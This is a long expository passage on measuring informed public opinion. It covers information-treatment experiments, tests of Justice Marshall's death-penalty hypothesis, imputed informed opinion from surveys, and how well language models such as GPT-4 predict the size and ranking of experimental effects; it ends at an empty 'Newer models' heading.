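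Purchases are simpler, because a buyer usually cares about a few things and can put a price on them. Suppose a shopper will pay $2 more for an efficient lightbulb than for an ordinary one, but $5 more after learning how much electricity it saves. Many economists would treat the $5 as the true extra value of the efficient bulb to the shopper, and the $3 difference as the size of the initial mistake. They could use such figures to judge whether a subsidy or a ban would leave buyers better off. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), whose work Haaland and colleagues describe, used information treatments to measure how much such biases matter in the lightbulb market.

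Treating the informed choice as the measure of welfare applies a full-information theory to one purchase. This requires that the shopper understand and believe the figure. Any effect of the figure must come from correcting a mistake rather than from making the shopper feel watched or guilty. The shopper must also not lack any other important fact, such as how the bulb's light looks in a living room, or still be making another mistake, such as caring too little about next year's bills.

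Allcott and Taubinsky checked whether participants were trying to please them. Participants in the same group had very different ideas of what the study was for, so it is unclear which way any wish to please would have pushed their choices. Those who adapt their behaviour more to what others expect also responded to the information no differently from the rest. These checks help rule out a wish to please as the explanation, but they can't show that a buyer given this one fact would make the same choice knowing all the others.

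### How much more beliefs move

| Experiment | Change in beliefs | Change in preferences | Later survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuziemko and colleagues, four sentences on the estate tax | Correct answers up from 12% to 50% | Support for raising the tax up from 21% to 32% | One month, for the full package only |
| Hopkins and colleagues, number of immigrants | Estimates down 6 to 11 points | No consistent change | None reported |
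| Grigorieff and colleagues, five statistics | More than half the gap between the parties | No change in the policy index | Four weeks: beliefs still about 0.2 standard deviations apart |
| Haaland and Roth, effects on jobs | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.14 standard deviations | Effects persisted |
| Nyhan and colleagues, fact-checks | More accurate, even among supporters | No measurable change in attitudes to Trump | None reported |

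Beliefs changed in all five cases, but average policy preferences or candidate ratings clearly changed in only two. Haaland and colleagues describe this gap between changes in beliefs and preferences more widely, and treat the jobs experiment, where the two changes were almost equal, as unusual. In a more typical case, Alesina and colleagues (2018) told people about social mobility. Participants raised their estimate of a poor child's chance of staying poor by 9.7 percentage points, but their average policy preferences essentially didn't change.

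Part of the gap comes from how researchers measure beliefs and preferences. To measure beliefs, they often ask participants for the fact they have just read. Preferences are opinions that also depend on everything else participants know and care about, so we should expect them to change less.

The newest large review of experiments on redistribution, by Marino and colleagues (2024), also found that preferences usually don't change. It covered 59 studies with 185 results for the effect of information about inequality on support for redistribution. *Do People Support Information Campaigns about Inequality?* (Blesse, Lergetporer and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 percent of those results showed no significant effect, 23 percent an increase and 14 percent a decrease.

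These counts of significant results are weak evidence of how large the effects are. If every fact raised support by 0.1 standard deviations and every experiment had 700 people per group, slightly more than half of the experiments would still find no significant effect, but almost none would find a significant decrease. If no fact had any effect, about 2.5 percent of results would be significant in each direction by chance, well below the 23 and 14 percent that the review found. Selective publication could explain some of the excess, but more probably some facts about inequality raise support for redistribution and others lower it.

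An older meta-analysis, *Learning about inequality and demand for redistribution* by Ciani, Fréget and Manfredi, combined 84 information treatments from 36 studies and found a small average effect on support for redistribution. People who had overestimated their place in the income distribution wanted more redistribution after learning their true place, and people who had underestimated it wanted less. Both changes were small, and they partly cancel out in the average.

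Simple facts can also have larger effects. *How do people of different political leanings respond to information on the wage gap?*, a summary of Hoy and colleagues (2025), reports that simple facts about wage inequality raised support for redistribution on a wide range of questions in several countries. In some cases they sharply narrowed the gap between far-left and far-right voters. Motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether it suits them, would be expected to widen that gap.

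### What remains after a few weeks

Changes in beliefs fade at very different speeds. In the experiments that Haaland and colleagues collect, the learning rate for house prices was 0.18 at first and 0.13 two months later, so most of the change remained. For the chance of a recession, it fell from 0.32 to 0.13 in two weeks. For inflation, about half the effect remained after two months. Grigorieff and colleagues found that people who had seen the true share of immigrants, 13 percent, gave an average answer of 15 percent four weeks later.

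There is less evidence about whether effects on preferences last, because an effect that starts near zero can't be seen to fade. Kuziemko and colleagues invited 1,039 participants back after a month, and 145 answered. Among those 145, the package had initially raised support for a higher estate tax by 34 points, and 20 points of that remained. The effect had shrunk by 42 percent by the paper's own figures, although they call it "virtually unchanged" in the introduction. With so few respondents, the 95 percent confidence interval for the later effect runs from about 2 to 37 points, so the effect could have faded almost completely or not at all.

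How long the effects last varies across experiments. Lecheler and de Vreese (2011), whom Kuziemko and colleagues cite, gave Dutch participants information about economic aid to Bulgaria and Romania. The effect on opinions was still there after one week but no longer significant after two. The effects in Haaland and Roth's experiment persisted in a disguised follow-up, as Settele's had. In Grigorieff and colleagues' follow-up, most effects on policy opinions were around 0.1 standard deviations, slightly larger than in the original survey, though the difference could be due to chance. A forecast of what people will want after receiving information therefore needs to specify how long afterward it applies. A forecast of twenty points would have been poor for the package's immediate effect on the returning participants but excellent for its effect a month later.

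### Why a preference might stay the same

If a participant reads a fact and keeps the same opinion, the opinion may never have depended on that fact. In an experiment with 3,066 Germans, Blesse and colleagues told some participants that 63 percent of results show no effect of information on support for redistribution. The share who thought that "no effect" was the most common result rose from 46 to 63 percent, but support for public information about inequality did not fall. When the researchers asked why an informed population matters, about 40 percent of respondents wrote that information is essential to democracy. People who value information for that reason can accept that it doesn't change opinions and still want the government to provide it.

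Or the participant may not have believed the fact. The research firm MORI asked 1,975 Britons for their opinions on health care, crime, asylum and the European Union, gave them the correct figures, and then asked whether these changed their views (Duffy and Cole, Prospect, 2005). Only about a fifth of those who had been wrong said yes. On the National Health Service, 23 percent were willing to reconsider when told the figures came from an independent source, compared with 16 percent when the source was the government. Of the people who kept their views, about a third disputed the figures or said they did not trust the government. Another third said conditions were different where they lived, which is compatible with believing the national figure. These shares are only rough, because the poll had no control group and people may not know their own reasons or may dislike admitting a mistake.

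A participant may also believe the fact, see that it undermines their opinion, and look for a way to keep the opinion. Rovelo and colleagues call this "shifting goalposts": someone who accepts that immigrants use less welfare than they thought now objects to something else about immigration. But in Grigorieff and colleagues' experiments, the people with the strongest views against immigration tended to change their views most, when they should have changed least if people generally defended their prior views. Haaland and colleagues also judge that corrections seldom strengthen the mistaken belief.

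The three explanations have different consequences for idealization. If Marta's opinion of the tax never depended on who pays it, then P(F(x, i)) = P(x), and "no change" is the correct prediction of what she would want if she knew. If she didn't believe the figure, she has not moved from x to F(x, i), and her answer is not evidence about her informed preference. If she believed it but defended her old opinion with poor reasoning, the survey measured what she wants with better information and the same faulty reasoning. Someone who also reasoned clearly might want something else, and a model that learned to predict the survey result would then be wrong about what that person wants.

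Measuring beliefs after the treatment helps identify people who never accepted the fact. Telling an independent reason from one invented to defend an opinion is harder. Suppose Marta accepts that few estates pay the estate tax, then says the tax is unfair because it taxes the same money twice. She may have invented this objection to save her opinion, or she may have held it all along. Researchers could ask participants to list all their reasons before showing them the fact. A reason that appears only afterwards is more likely to be invented, though some people will have forgotten to mention it earlier.

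### "No change" as a rival forecast

Because most effects are small, a forecaster who always predicts no change will usually be nearly right. People seem to underestimate how often information has no effect. Blesse and colleagues asked participants, before telling them anything, how likely information about inequality was to raise, lower or leave unchanged support for redistribution. On average, participants gave "no effect" a probability of 36 percent, but 63 percent of the published results showed no significant effect.

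A model can get the direction of every effect right, rank the effects perfectly, and still have larger errors than a forecast of "no change". Suppose it predicts each effect to be three times its true size. When the true effect is 2 points, it predicts 6 and misses by 4, while "no change" misses by 2. Its errors are twice as large for every other effect too. In general, a model that multiplies every true effect by k beats "no change" only if k is between 0 and 2. Its predictions correlate perfectly with the true effects for any positive k, so a high correlation doesn't show that the model would beat a forecaster who knows nothing about the facts. The model also needs to be calibrated, meaning that its predicted effects are about the right size.

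When an effect is small, noise makes it hard to show that a model predicts better than "no change", and it can take many experiments even if the model is exactly right. Suppose the true effect is 1 point and a model predicts exactly that. In an experiment like the one on bus lanes, with 1,000 people per group, the measured effect will be closer to 0 than to 1 about a third of the time. With 100 per group, this happens about 44 percent of the time.

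Exceptions like the estate tax strongly affect the comparison. The package that Kuziemko and colleagues used had these effects, in percentage points: 5.0 on support for taxing millionaires, 3.3 on the minimum wage, 1.5 on plans to vote Democratic, 6.5 on willingness to petition a senator for a higher estate tax, and 35.7 on support for raising that tax. A crude forecaster who predicted 10 points for everything would miss the first four by an average of 5.9 points, while a forecast of no change would miss them by 4.1. With the fifth result included, the average misses are 9.9 points for the crude forecaster and 10.4 for no change. That one result puts the crude forecaster ahead, even though the forecaster did not know which opinion would move.

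A fair test therefore needs both ordinary and unusual facts, chosen before anyone knows the results. A model can win on a test of only famous successes by always predicting large changes, while a test of only typical facts can't show whether a model would have identified exceptions such as the estate tax. The average effect in earlier experiments is another useful baseline, because it reflects any general tendency for information to move opinion one way but doesn't depend on the particular fact. A model that beats both baselines on new experiments must be getting something right about which facts matter to which preferences.

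## Informed opinion predicted before language models

In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the US Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend the death penalty. Justice Thurgood Marshall, one of the five, gave opinion polls little weight because most Americans knew almost nothing about the penalty. He based part of his opinion instead on a prediction that people who knew what the penalty was for and what was wrong with it would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable". Researchers have been testing this prediction since 1976.

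In the 1990s, political scientists began to estimate informed opinion statistically, by comparing people who knew a lot about politics with similar people who knew little. Another researcher later checked such estimates against the answers of people who had spent time learning about the issues.

### Marshall's forecast

Marshall thought an informed citizen would need to know that the death penalty deters murder no better than life imprisonment and costs more. He added that convicted murderers are usually model prisoners and almost always obey the law after release. He was nearly certain that such facts would persuade the average citizen that the penalty was unwise. He was less sure that they would make it seem immoral, because people might want retribution. But he could not believe that Americans would "knowingly support purposeless vengeance", so he concluded that most of them, once informed,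 would also consider the penalty immoral. For anyone still hesitating, he included facts about discrimination and the execution of innocent people. He noted, for example, that 405 of the 455 people executed for rape since 1930 were black.

This idealization is less demanding than Brandt's or Railton's. Marshall said that people did not have to react rationally. He asked how ordinary citizens, with their ordinary emotions, would respond to the facts. In the notation used earlier, his informed citizen has undergone F many times but never G.

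Justice Lewis Powell objected that the conclusion was speculative. Marshall agreed, but said that judges know from intuition and long experience of other people what the public would not knowingly tolerate. He stood by his prediction four years later in *Gregg v Georgia* (1976), after states had passed new death penalty laws. He admitted that the new laws had a significant bearing on what Americans found acceptable, but he did not think they settled the matter, since the public was still uninformed.

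Researchers drew three hypotheses from his opinion:

1. Americans know little about the death penalty.
2. If they were fully informed, they would reject it.
3. People who support it as retribution will not change their minds when they learn more.

The last of these differs slightly from what Marshall wrote. He raised retribution as a possible obstacle but argued that it would not stop an informed public from rejecting the penalty. If many people support the penalty as retribution and no fact can change their minds, his main forecast is doubtful.

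### Tests with short essays

Vidmar and Sarat (1976), in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*, published the first test. They chose 181 adults at random in Amherst, Massachusetts, and randomly assigned each to read one of four essays. One essay attacked the idea that the death penalty deters murder. Another described discrimination, botched executions and the psychological effects of years on death row. The third combined these two, and the fourth was on an unrelated topic. Clarke, Lambert and Whitt, in *Executing the Innocent*, report that the essays about the death penalty substantially reduced support for it but did not turn a majority against it. Cox (2010), in *Assessing the Malleability of Student Death Penalty Attitudes*, says that most of these reductions were not statistically significant.

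Random assignment makes it likely that the essays caused any change in opinion. But the essays argued only against the death penalty, and they left out two of Marshall's own points, its cost and the risk of executing the innocent. The whole session lasted an hour, so participants had little time to think.

Lambert and Clarke (2001), whose experiment Cox describes, filled one of these gaps. They randomly assigned 730 students in Michigan to read about innocent people on death row, about deterrence, or about an unrelated subject. The innocence essay significantly reduced support for the death penalty, but the deterrence essay did not. The deterrence result fits an earlier survey of 500 Californians (Ellsworth and Ross 1983), in which most said their opinion would stay the same even if they turned out to be wrong about deterrence.

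Cox then tried to find out which facts matter most. She randomly assigned 362 students to read short texts on wrongful convictions, racial discrimination, discrimination against the poor, deterrence, cost, or all five, or to a control group that read none. Support changed significantly among students who read only about discrimination against the poor or only about cost. It did not change significantly among those who read about all five subjects or only about wrongful convictions, which had been the effective subject in Michigan.

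When Cox compared the groups, the size of the change did not depend significantly on which text students had read, so the results do not show that cost persuades people and innocence does not. One group's change can just reach statistical significance while another's just misses it, even if the two are almost the same size. If each fact reduced support a little and the effects added up, the students who read all five should have changed the most. They may have changed by an amount the experiment was too small to detect, but there is no sign here that the effects added up.

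### Tests with whole courses

Because reading an essay doesn't make anyone fully informed, Bohm, Clark and Aveni (1991), in *Knowledge and death penalty opinion*, studied 190 students in Alabama who took a course on the death penalty for two hours a day over four weeks. The course covered deterrence, cost, discrimination, religion, retribution and the conviction of innocent people. The researchers also questioned 82 students in other courses for comparison. Support fell modestly among students who took the course, but most still favoured the death penalty at the end. Clarke and colleagues consider the effect about as modest as the one in Amherst, where people read for less than an hour.

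Students chose these courses themselves, so assignment was not random. Someone who signs up for forty hours on the death penalty may be unusually ready to reconsider it, or unusually attached to an opinion. A comparison class does not solve this problem, but it helps separate the effect of the course from the effect of outside events. Suppose support for the death penalty falls by 8 points during the course, while newspapers are reporting that a man on death row was innocent. If support also falls by 5 points in the comparison class, the course probably accounts for only about 3 of the 8 points.

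The teacher's influence is harder to account for. Cox notes that in several of the courses Bohm studied, the instructor told students at the start that he opposed the death penalty. He presented both sides and argued against whatever view students expressed. Some may still have moved towards his opinion, perhaps in the hope of a better grade, which is the kind of influence Brandt wanted to exclude.

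Bohm and Vogel (2004), in *More Than Ten Years After*, followed up with former students. Support had fallen significantly by the end of the course, but two to three years later it had returned to its starting level, and after more than ten years it was slightly higher still. These students had not been randomly assigned either, and other events over those ten years could have changed their views. The rebound counts against Marshall's prediction only if the former students still remembered what they had learned. And if the students were partly just agreeing with their instructor at the end of the course, the low support measured then was not their informed opinion.

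Other courses have given mixed results. Cochran and Chamlin (2005), in *Can Information Change Public Opinion?*, followed 70 students through a six-week course in Florida, with no comparison group, and found that those who learned more tended to move in the direction Marshall predicted. Lee, Bohm and Pazzani (2014), in *Knowledge And Death Penalty Opinion*, used a comparison class without random assignment and found no evidence that knowledge lowers support for the death penalty.

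*The Impact of Specific Knowledge on Death Penalty Opposition* (Harmon, Falco and Taylor, 2022) studied 122 students of an instructor who took care not to reveal a position, with no comparison group. The students' average score on an 18-question test rose from 49 to 64 percent, and their opposition to the death penalty rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their willingness to witness or take part in an execution did not change significantly. The researchers suspect that the effect was small because the teaching was neutral. If so, part of the effect in less neutral courses came from slanted teaching.

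In *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and its Antithesis*, Kennedy-Kollar and Mandery (2010) gave each of 187 students deliberately one-sided information that either supported or opposed the death penalty. Students who had begun as opponents became significantly less opposed, while those who had begun as supporters did not change significantly. A supporter of the death penalty could therefore have used different facts to predict the opposite of what Marshall did, and that prediction would have done at least as well in this experiment.

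The result comes from comparing students with their own earlier answers, so it does not benefit from random assignment, even if chance decided who received which side. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time because their answers vary from day to day. This may explain some of the opponents' softening, although the supporters should then have softened too.

More information may still matter. In *Does depth of information matter?*, Harmon, Taylor and colleagues (2024) compared a semester-long course on the death penalty with a one-week lecture in a criminal justice course and with a sociology course that did not cover the subject. Of the 168 students, those in the long course were the most likely to become both better informed about the death penalty and more opposed to it. But these were again ordinary classes, and students who choose a whole semester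 on the death penalty differ from those who hear about it for a week in an introductory course.

### Retribution and the verdict on Marshall

Several researchers also measured how strongly participants believed in retribution, to see whether this belief made people harder to move.

| Test | Random assignment | People who strongly favoured retribution |
|---|---|---|
| Vidmar and Sarat | Yes | Changed very little, while others changed more |
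| Bohm and colleagues | No | No significant change, while support fell among others |
| Cochran and Chamlin | No, and no comparison group | No more resistant than others |
| Cox | Yes | Belief in retribution did not explain who changed |
| Lee and colleagues | No | No change, but others did not change either |

The two randomized tests had conflicting results, as did the courses. One reason may be that the researchers supplied different facts. Clarke and colleagues point out that someone who supports the death penalty as retribution still relies on the factual belief that the people being executed are guilty. Such a person can consistently ignore evidence about deterrence, but not evidence that courts often condemn innocent people. The Amherst essays did not mention innocence. In the terms used for Marta, such support is partly a derived preference, so predicting which facts will change it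 requires knowing what it is derived from.

Marshall's main forecast usually got the direction of change right but not its size. A majority ended up opposed to the death penalty in only one test, a small Canadian experiment by Vidmar and Dittenhoffer (1981). Students read a 3,500-word essay and further material, then discussed it in groups, and 71 percent opposed the penalty afterwards. But the experiment had only 39 students, including the control group, and did not assign them randomly. In most of the other tests, a forecast of no change would probably have been closer than Marshall's.

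The outcome also depends on which alternative the question offers. In Wright, Bohm and Jamieson's (1995) study of a later course, support for the death penalty was lower when the alternative was guaranteed life imprisonment without parole. Marshall did not say which alternative his informed citizens would have in mind.

He could correctly reply that none of these people was fully informed. After a semester, the students in the 2022 study still got more than a third of the questions wrong. But if he explained every disappointing result this way, no result could count against the forecast. A better defence would be to show that opposition keeps growing as people learn more. The comparison of long and short courses gives some support for this, but the similar results from an hour in Amherst and forty hours in Alabama give some reason to doubt it.

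### Estimating informed opinion without informing anyone

Larry Bartels (1996) and Scott Althaus (1998) avoided the difficulty of teaching people by using data from ordinary election surveys. Many of these surveys include a short test of political knowledge, with questions such as who holds a certain office or what a certain party proposes. Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Political Knowledge*, explains how researchers use such a test to estimate informed opinion. The result is often called imputed informed opinion.

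Researchers first fit a regression, an equation that predicts each person's opinion from their knowledge score and characteristics such as age, income, education and ethnicity. They then raise everyone's knowledge score to the maximum, keep the other characteristics the same, and use the equation to predict each person's opinion. The average of these predictions is the imputed informed opinion. The difference between it and actual opinion is called the information effect.

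Take an invented survey about the inheritance tax, with a knowledge test scored from 0 to 4. Let K be a person's score, and let D be 1 for graduates and 0 for everyone else. Suppose the regression gives

support (%) = 40 + 4K + 22D − 8KD.

The last term lets the relationship between knowledge and opinion differ by group. Each extra correct answer goes with 4 points more support among people without a degree and 4 points less among graduates.

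| | Share of sample | Average score | Actual support | Imputed support at a score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No degree | 60% | 1 | 44% | 56% |
| Degree | 40% | 3 | 50% | 46% |
| Everyone | 100% | 1.8 | 46.4% | 52% |

The information effect is 5.6 points, enough to turn a minority into a majority. It is smaller than the 12-point change among people without a degree, because graduates move in the opposite direction.

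Simply reporting what the best-informed respondents think would give too much weight to graduates. If nine out of ten people with a perfect score have degrees, 47 percent of perfect scorers support the tax, compared with the imputed 52 percent. The regression corrects for this by estimating what each group would think if it knew more, then weighting each group by its share of the population. But very few people without a degree score 4, so the estimate for the largest group in the survey depends on a few unusual members, or on extending a line beyond most of the data.

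Bartels applied this approach to US presidential elections and estimated that Democrats do almost 2 percentage points better, and incumbents almost 5 points better, than they would if every voter were fully informed. Althaus, in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied it to policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies. He concluded that polls can make the public look more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would be if everyone were equally well informed. In a 2003 book summarized by Ahlstrom-Vij, Althaus put the average difference between actual and imputed opinion at 6.5 points. Informed opinion was less conservative on the environment and equal rights, for example, and more conservative on moral issues and the proper limits of government.

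Estimates for elections elsewhere are mostly smaller. The average effect was 2.3 points across parties in six Canadian elections and 3.5 points in three countries' elections to the European Parliament. The winner would probably have been different in two of six Swedish elections.

### What a knowledge score leaves out

In these studies, "fully informed" means a perfect score on the test. The political scientist Arthur Lupia objects that the questions reflect what academics and journalists care about, and asks how knowing the Chief Justice's name helps a citizen. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that the questions work like a medical test. Knowing that the House of Commons has more than 100 members doesn't make anyone a competent voter, but people who follow politics usually know it, and other people often don't.

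This is a good defence of the test as a measure of who is knowledgeable, but it makes the estimates harder to interpret. If the right answer is only a sign that someone follows politics, the regression compares people who follow politics with people who don't, and these groups differ in much more than the facts they know. Those who follow politics may have grown up in political families, have more politically active friends, or feel more loyal to a party. In the invented survey, perhaps trade union members without a degree both hear more about politics and support the tax out of solidarity. Then teaching non-members without a degree more facts would not raise their support by 4 points per correct answer, and might not raise it at all. Adding union membership to the regression would fix that problem, but researchers can only adjust for what the survey measured.

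A randomized experiment avoids this problem and can give a quite different result. In the immigration research by Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, people who gave higher estimates of the number of immigrants tended to be more hostile to them, but correcting the estimates did not consistently change attitudes.

Measuring knowledge after a vote can also bias the estimate. Ahlstrom-Vij estimates that if everyone in a British sample had been fully informed, support for staying in the European Union in the 2016 referendum would have differed by 4.3 points, but the knowledge test comes from a survey in March 2019. Some people probably became interested in politics because of the referendum and the years of argument that followed, so their scores may partly result from how they felt about the vote. Political knowledge is fairly stable for most people, which limits this problem, but the regression cannot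 establish whether the knowledge or the opinion came first.

In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), Martin Gilens tested a different weakness. A person can know how government works and still be wrong about the facts that bear on a particular policy, such as whether crime is rising or how much of the federal budget goes to foreign aid. Gilens found that measures of general political knowledge did not adequately capture the effect of knowing such facts. He also gave such facts to randomly chosen people in survey experiments, and the facts changed their opinions. The effect was largest among people with the most general knowledge, perhaps because they could more easily see what a new fact implied for a policy.

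That last result is hard to reconcile with imputed opinion, which treats someone with a perfect score on the general test as fully informed and so predicts that this person would not change. Gilens found that people like this changed the most. The two approaches estimate different things. Gilens's experiment, like Marta's single step, compares P(F(x, i)) with P(x) for a specified fact i. An imputed opinion predicts, without specifying any fact, what a person would think if they resembled the most politically knowledgeable people of the same age, income and education, including whatever habits of mind those people tend to have. If knowledgeable people are also more partisan in how they treat evidence, as some psychologists argue, the imputed opinion includes that partisanship.

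### Comparing imputed opinion with deliberation

*Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis, 2003) compared imputed opinion with the results of deliberative polling, in which people answer the same questions before and after reading balanced materials, questioning experts and discussing the issues in small groups. Both sets of estimates came from the same respondents, so differences between samples could not explain any disagreement between the two sets.

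In a range of prominent policy areas, both methods indicated that knowing more about politics strongly affects individuals' preferences. Many of these individual changes cancelled out in the total, as they do in the invented survey, and the effect on overall opinion was usually modest, though it was substantial on a significant minority of issues. Sturgis describes the two methods' estimates as broadly similar and takes this as some support for both.

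When regressions and deliberative polls give similar answers, it is less likely that both are badly wrong, because the two methods have different weaknesses. A regression can mistake the effects of an interest in politics for the effects of knowledge. A deliberative poll avoids this problem by measuring changes in the same people, but a persuasive neighbour at the table or the way the organizers wrote the materials may influence participants.

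The strength of this evidence depends on which questions the two methods agree on. Suppose becoming informed would change opinion by less than 2 points on eight out of ten questions, and by 10 points on the other two. If both methods produced estimates near zero for every question, they would agree closely on all ten but miss the two large changes. Since most overall shifts were modest in Sturgis's comparison, agreement on the typical issue is weak evidence. Agreement about which issues have large shifts, and in which direction, would be much stronger evidence.

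The methods may also share an error. People who follow politics absorb opinions as well as facts from politicians, journalists and experts. Participants in a deliberative poll meet experts and politicians in person. If both groups move towards the opinions respectable in those circles, the regression and the deliberative poll will agree, even on issues where the facts alone would have changed nobody's mind.

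For example, suppose two methods each estimate the effect of information on many issues, and each estimate is the sum of three independent parts: the true effect, an error that both methods share, and an error of the method's own. Across issues, each method's own error has a variance of 2, and the true effect and the shared error together have a variance of 4. The two sets of estimates then have a correlation of 4/6, or about 0.67, however that variance of 4 is divided. If there is no shared error, each method has a correlation of about 0.82 with the truth. If the shared error has a variance of 3 and the true effect a variance of 1, that correlation is only about 0.41. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the agreement alone how accurate the methods are.

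A randomized experiment could help test whether the two methods agree because of a shared error. Researchers would choose an issue on which both methods predict a large shift in opinion, teach the main facts on each side to a random half of a new sample, and leave out the discussion and the experts. If opinion moved about as far as predicted, shared error would be a less likely explanation. If it hardly moved even though people had learned and believed the facts, the predicted shift probably came from something other than those facts.

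## How well language models predict average shifts

Thurgood Marshall relied only on intuition when he predicted what an informed public would think of the death penalty. Bartels and Althaus needed surveys in which some people already knew more than others. With a language model, researchers need only the text of the fact and the question. They ask the model to answer as a certain person would, with and without the fact, and take the difference as the prediction. Several teams have compared these predictions with the results of real experiments. The models are often good at predicting which treatments will change people's answers more, but they predict the size of the changes less reliably. The newest models predict size better, at least when researchers ask for it directly.

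### From simulated answers to a predicted effect

To simulate the bus-lane experiment, researchers would write short profiles of residents in proportions that match the town. One profile might describe a 58-year-old woman who left school at 16 and votes conservative. They would ask the model how strongly each person supports the plan, from 0 to 100, first without the sentence about parking spaces and then with it. If the average answer rose from 55 to 62, the predicted effect would be 7 points, compared with 4 among the human participants.

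Let z be a profile, g(z) the model's answer without the fact, and g(z, i) its answer with fact i. With N profiles, the predicted average effect is

(1/N) × Σ [g(zⱼ, i) − g(zⱼ)].

This is an estimate of the average of P(F(x, i)) − P(x). But z is a few lines about a person, while x includes everything that affects what the person wants.

As *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, the same simulated respondent can answer both with and without the information, which no real person can do. This removes chance differences between the groups. But adding more simulated respondents only measures the model's own response more precisely. If the model overreacts to the sentence about parking, the estimate will stay at 7 points however many profiles are added.

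Answers given without the fact may be harder to predict than answers given with it. Many people in a control group are wrong about the fact, but the true figure was probably in the model's training data. To answer as Marta, the model has to respond like someone who thinks nearly every family pays inheritance tax. If the true figure influences its answer, the simulated control group is partly informed, and the predicted effect will probably be too small.

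### Seventy survey experiments

In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. The experiments had 119,330 participants, about 1,700 per experiment, and measured 469 effects. The original researchers had registered their plans in advance, which limits selective reporting. Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, simulate the participants in each condition.

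The predicted effects correlated strongly with the measured ones. In their 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85, using a slightly different version of the archive with 476 effects. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. The economist Bickley, describing the *Nature* study, says combining the model's forecasts with human ones worked better than using either alone, so their errors probably differ in part.

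GPT-4's predicted effects were also about twice as large as the real ones. A model can match human forecasters and still make this error, because people can overestimate effects too. The Germans in Blesse and colleagues' survey, for example, greatly underestimated how often information has no effect.

The team also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy is a large experiment that compares many treatments on the same outcome, such as 25 ways to reduce hostility between parties. Correlations were lower here but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

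One likely reason is that the treatments in a megastudy usually all aim to move the outcome in the same direction. In a mixed collection of experiments, some effects are positive and others negative, and a forecaster can score well just by getting the direction right. Suppose the true effects are 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 points, equally often up and down. Someone who knows every direction but predicts the same size each time will have a correlation of 0.90 with the truth. If all the effects are positive, that forecaster makes the same prediction for every treatment and can't rank them. Most people could guess that learning how few estates pay the estate tax raises support for it, but guessing whether support will rise by 1 point or by 11 is much harder.

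The overall correlation is also weak evidence of how well models predict the effects of facts in particular. Survey experiments in political science and psychology test alternative wordings, invented scenarios and emotional appeals as well as information, and the correlation pools all 469 effects, whatever their kind. A model could correctly predict the 29-point effect of Kuziemko and colleagues' slide with the mansion and still be wrong about the 11-point effect of the four dry sentences.

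Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Bickley warns that the model could help someone choose the most effective harmful messages. The model can predict whether a message will persuade people even if the message is false, so anyone who uses such a model to predict informed preferences has to check separately that the facts are true, relevant and fairly chosen.

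### Ranking and size

Suppose three facts about a policy would raise support for it by 1, 2 and 3 points.

| | Fact A | Fact B | Fact C | Correlation with true effects | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 1 | 2 | 3 | | |
| Model that doubles every effect | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| "No change" | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 2 |
| Model that predicts about 2 each time | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | −1 | 0.73 |

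The doubling model ranks the facts in the correct order, but its predictions are no more accurate than predicting "no change". The model in the last row makes the most accurate predictions, even though it ranks the facts in exactly the reverse order.

For some purposes the ranking is enough. A researcher who can test only three facts out of thirty can use it to choose the ones likely to matter most. But suppose 46 percent of voters support a tax and a model predicts that learning who pays it would add 6 points. If the true effect is 3 points, support would reach only 49 percent, and the model has wrongly predicted an informed majority for the tax.

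The right correction for a model's predictions varies. Halving them works if the model always doubles the true effect, but Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes a test in which gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, recovered only 39 percent of the human effect. Halving those predictions would have left about 20 percent of the effect.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) uses headline tests from the website Upworthy, which showed different headlines for the same article to randomly chosen visitors and counted the clicks. The paper examines 417 cases in which one headline was phrased as a question and the other was not. The researchers fitted a correction on some of the tests and checked it on others. A straight-line correction missed the human result by 3.8 standard errors, but more flexible methods came within sampling error of it.

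The bias can also depend on the model. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemma and Llama all got the directions of the human effects right. GPT-5.2 came closest to their sizes, while Gemma's effects were too small and Llama's were much too large.

A correction learned from old experiments assumes that the model's predictions relate to human answers in the same way in the new experiment. Spotify calls this comparability. Researchers can check it on past data but not for a treatment they haven't tried, and it becomes less plausible the more the treatment differs from earlier ones. Headlines are a nearly ideal case because they are much alike. A correction fitted on facts about taxes might work for another fact about taxes, but there is less reason to trust it for facts about the death penalty.

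### The limit set by noisy measurements

Sampling error puts a ceiling on even a perfect forecaster's correlation with the measured effects. If T is the variance of the true effects and E the variance of the sampling errors, and the two are independent, the highest correlation that a forecaster can expect is

√(T / (T + E)).

When true effects and sampling errors have equal variance, even a perfect forecast of the true effects would have an expected correlation of only √(1/2), or about 0.71, with the measured effects. Dividing a forecaster's correlation with the measured effects by this ceiling estimates the correlation with the true effects. A forecaster with a measured correlation of 0.60 would have an estimated correlation of about 0.85 with the true effects.

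The formula can also be used to find an upper limit on the share of sampling error. If GPT-4 reached 0.85, the ceiling in that archive was probably at least 0.85, which would mean that sampling error made up at most about 28 percent of the variance in the measured effects. The ceiling may be lower in megastudies because their treatments resemble each other. The true effects may then vary less, so the same amount of sampling error makes up a larger share of the variance. Sampling error may therefore explain part of GPT-4's weaker result there.

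However, noise doesn't explain why the predictions are twice as large as the measured effects on average, because sampling errors make measured effects too large about as often as too small.

### Newer models

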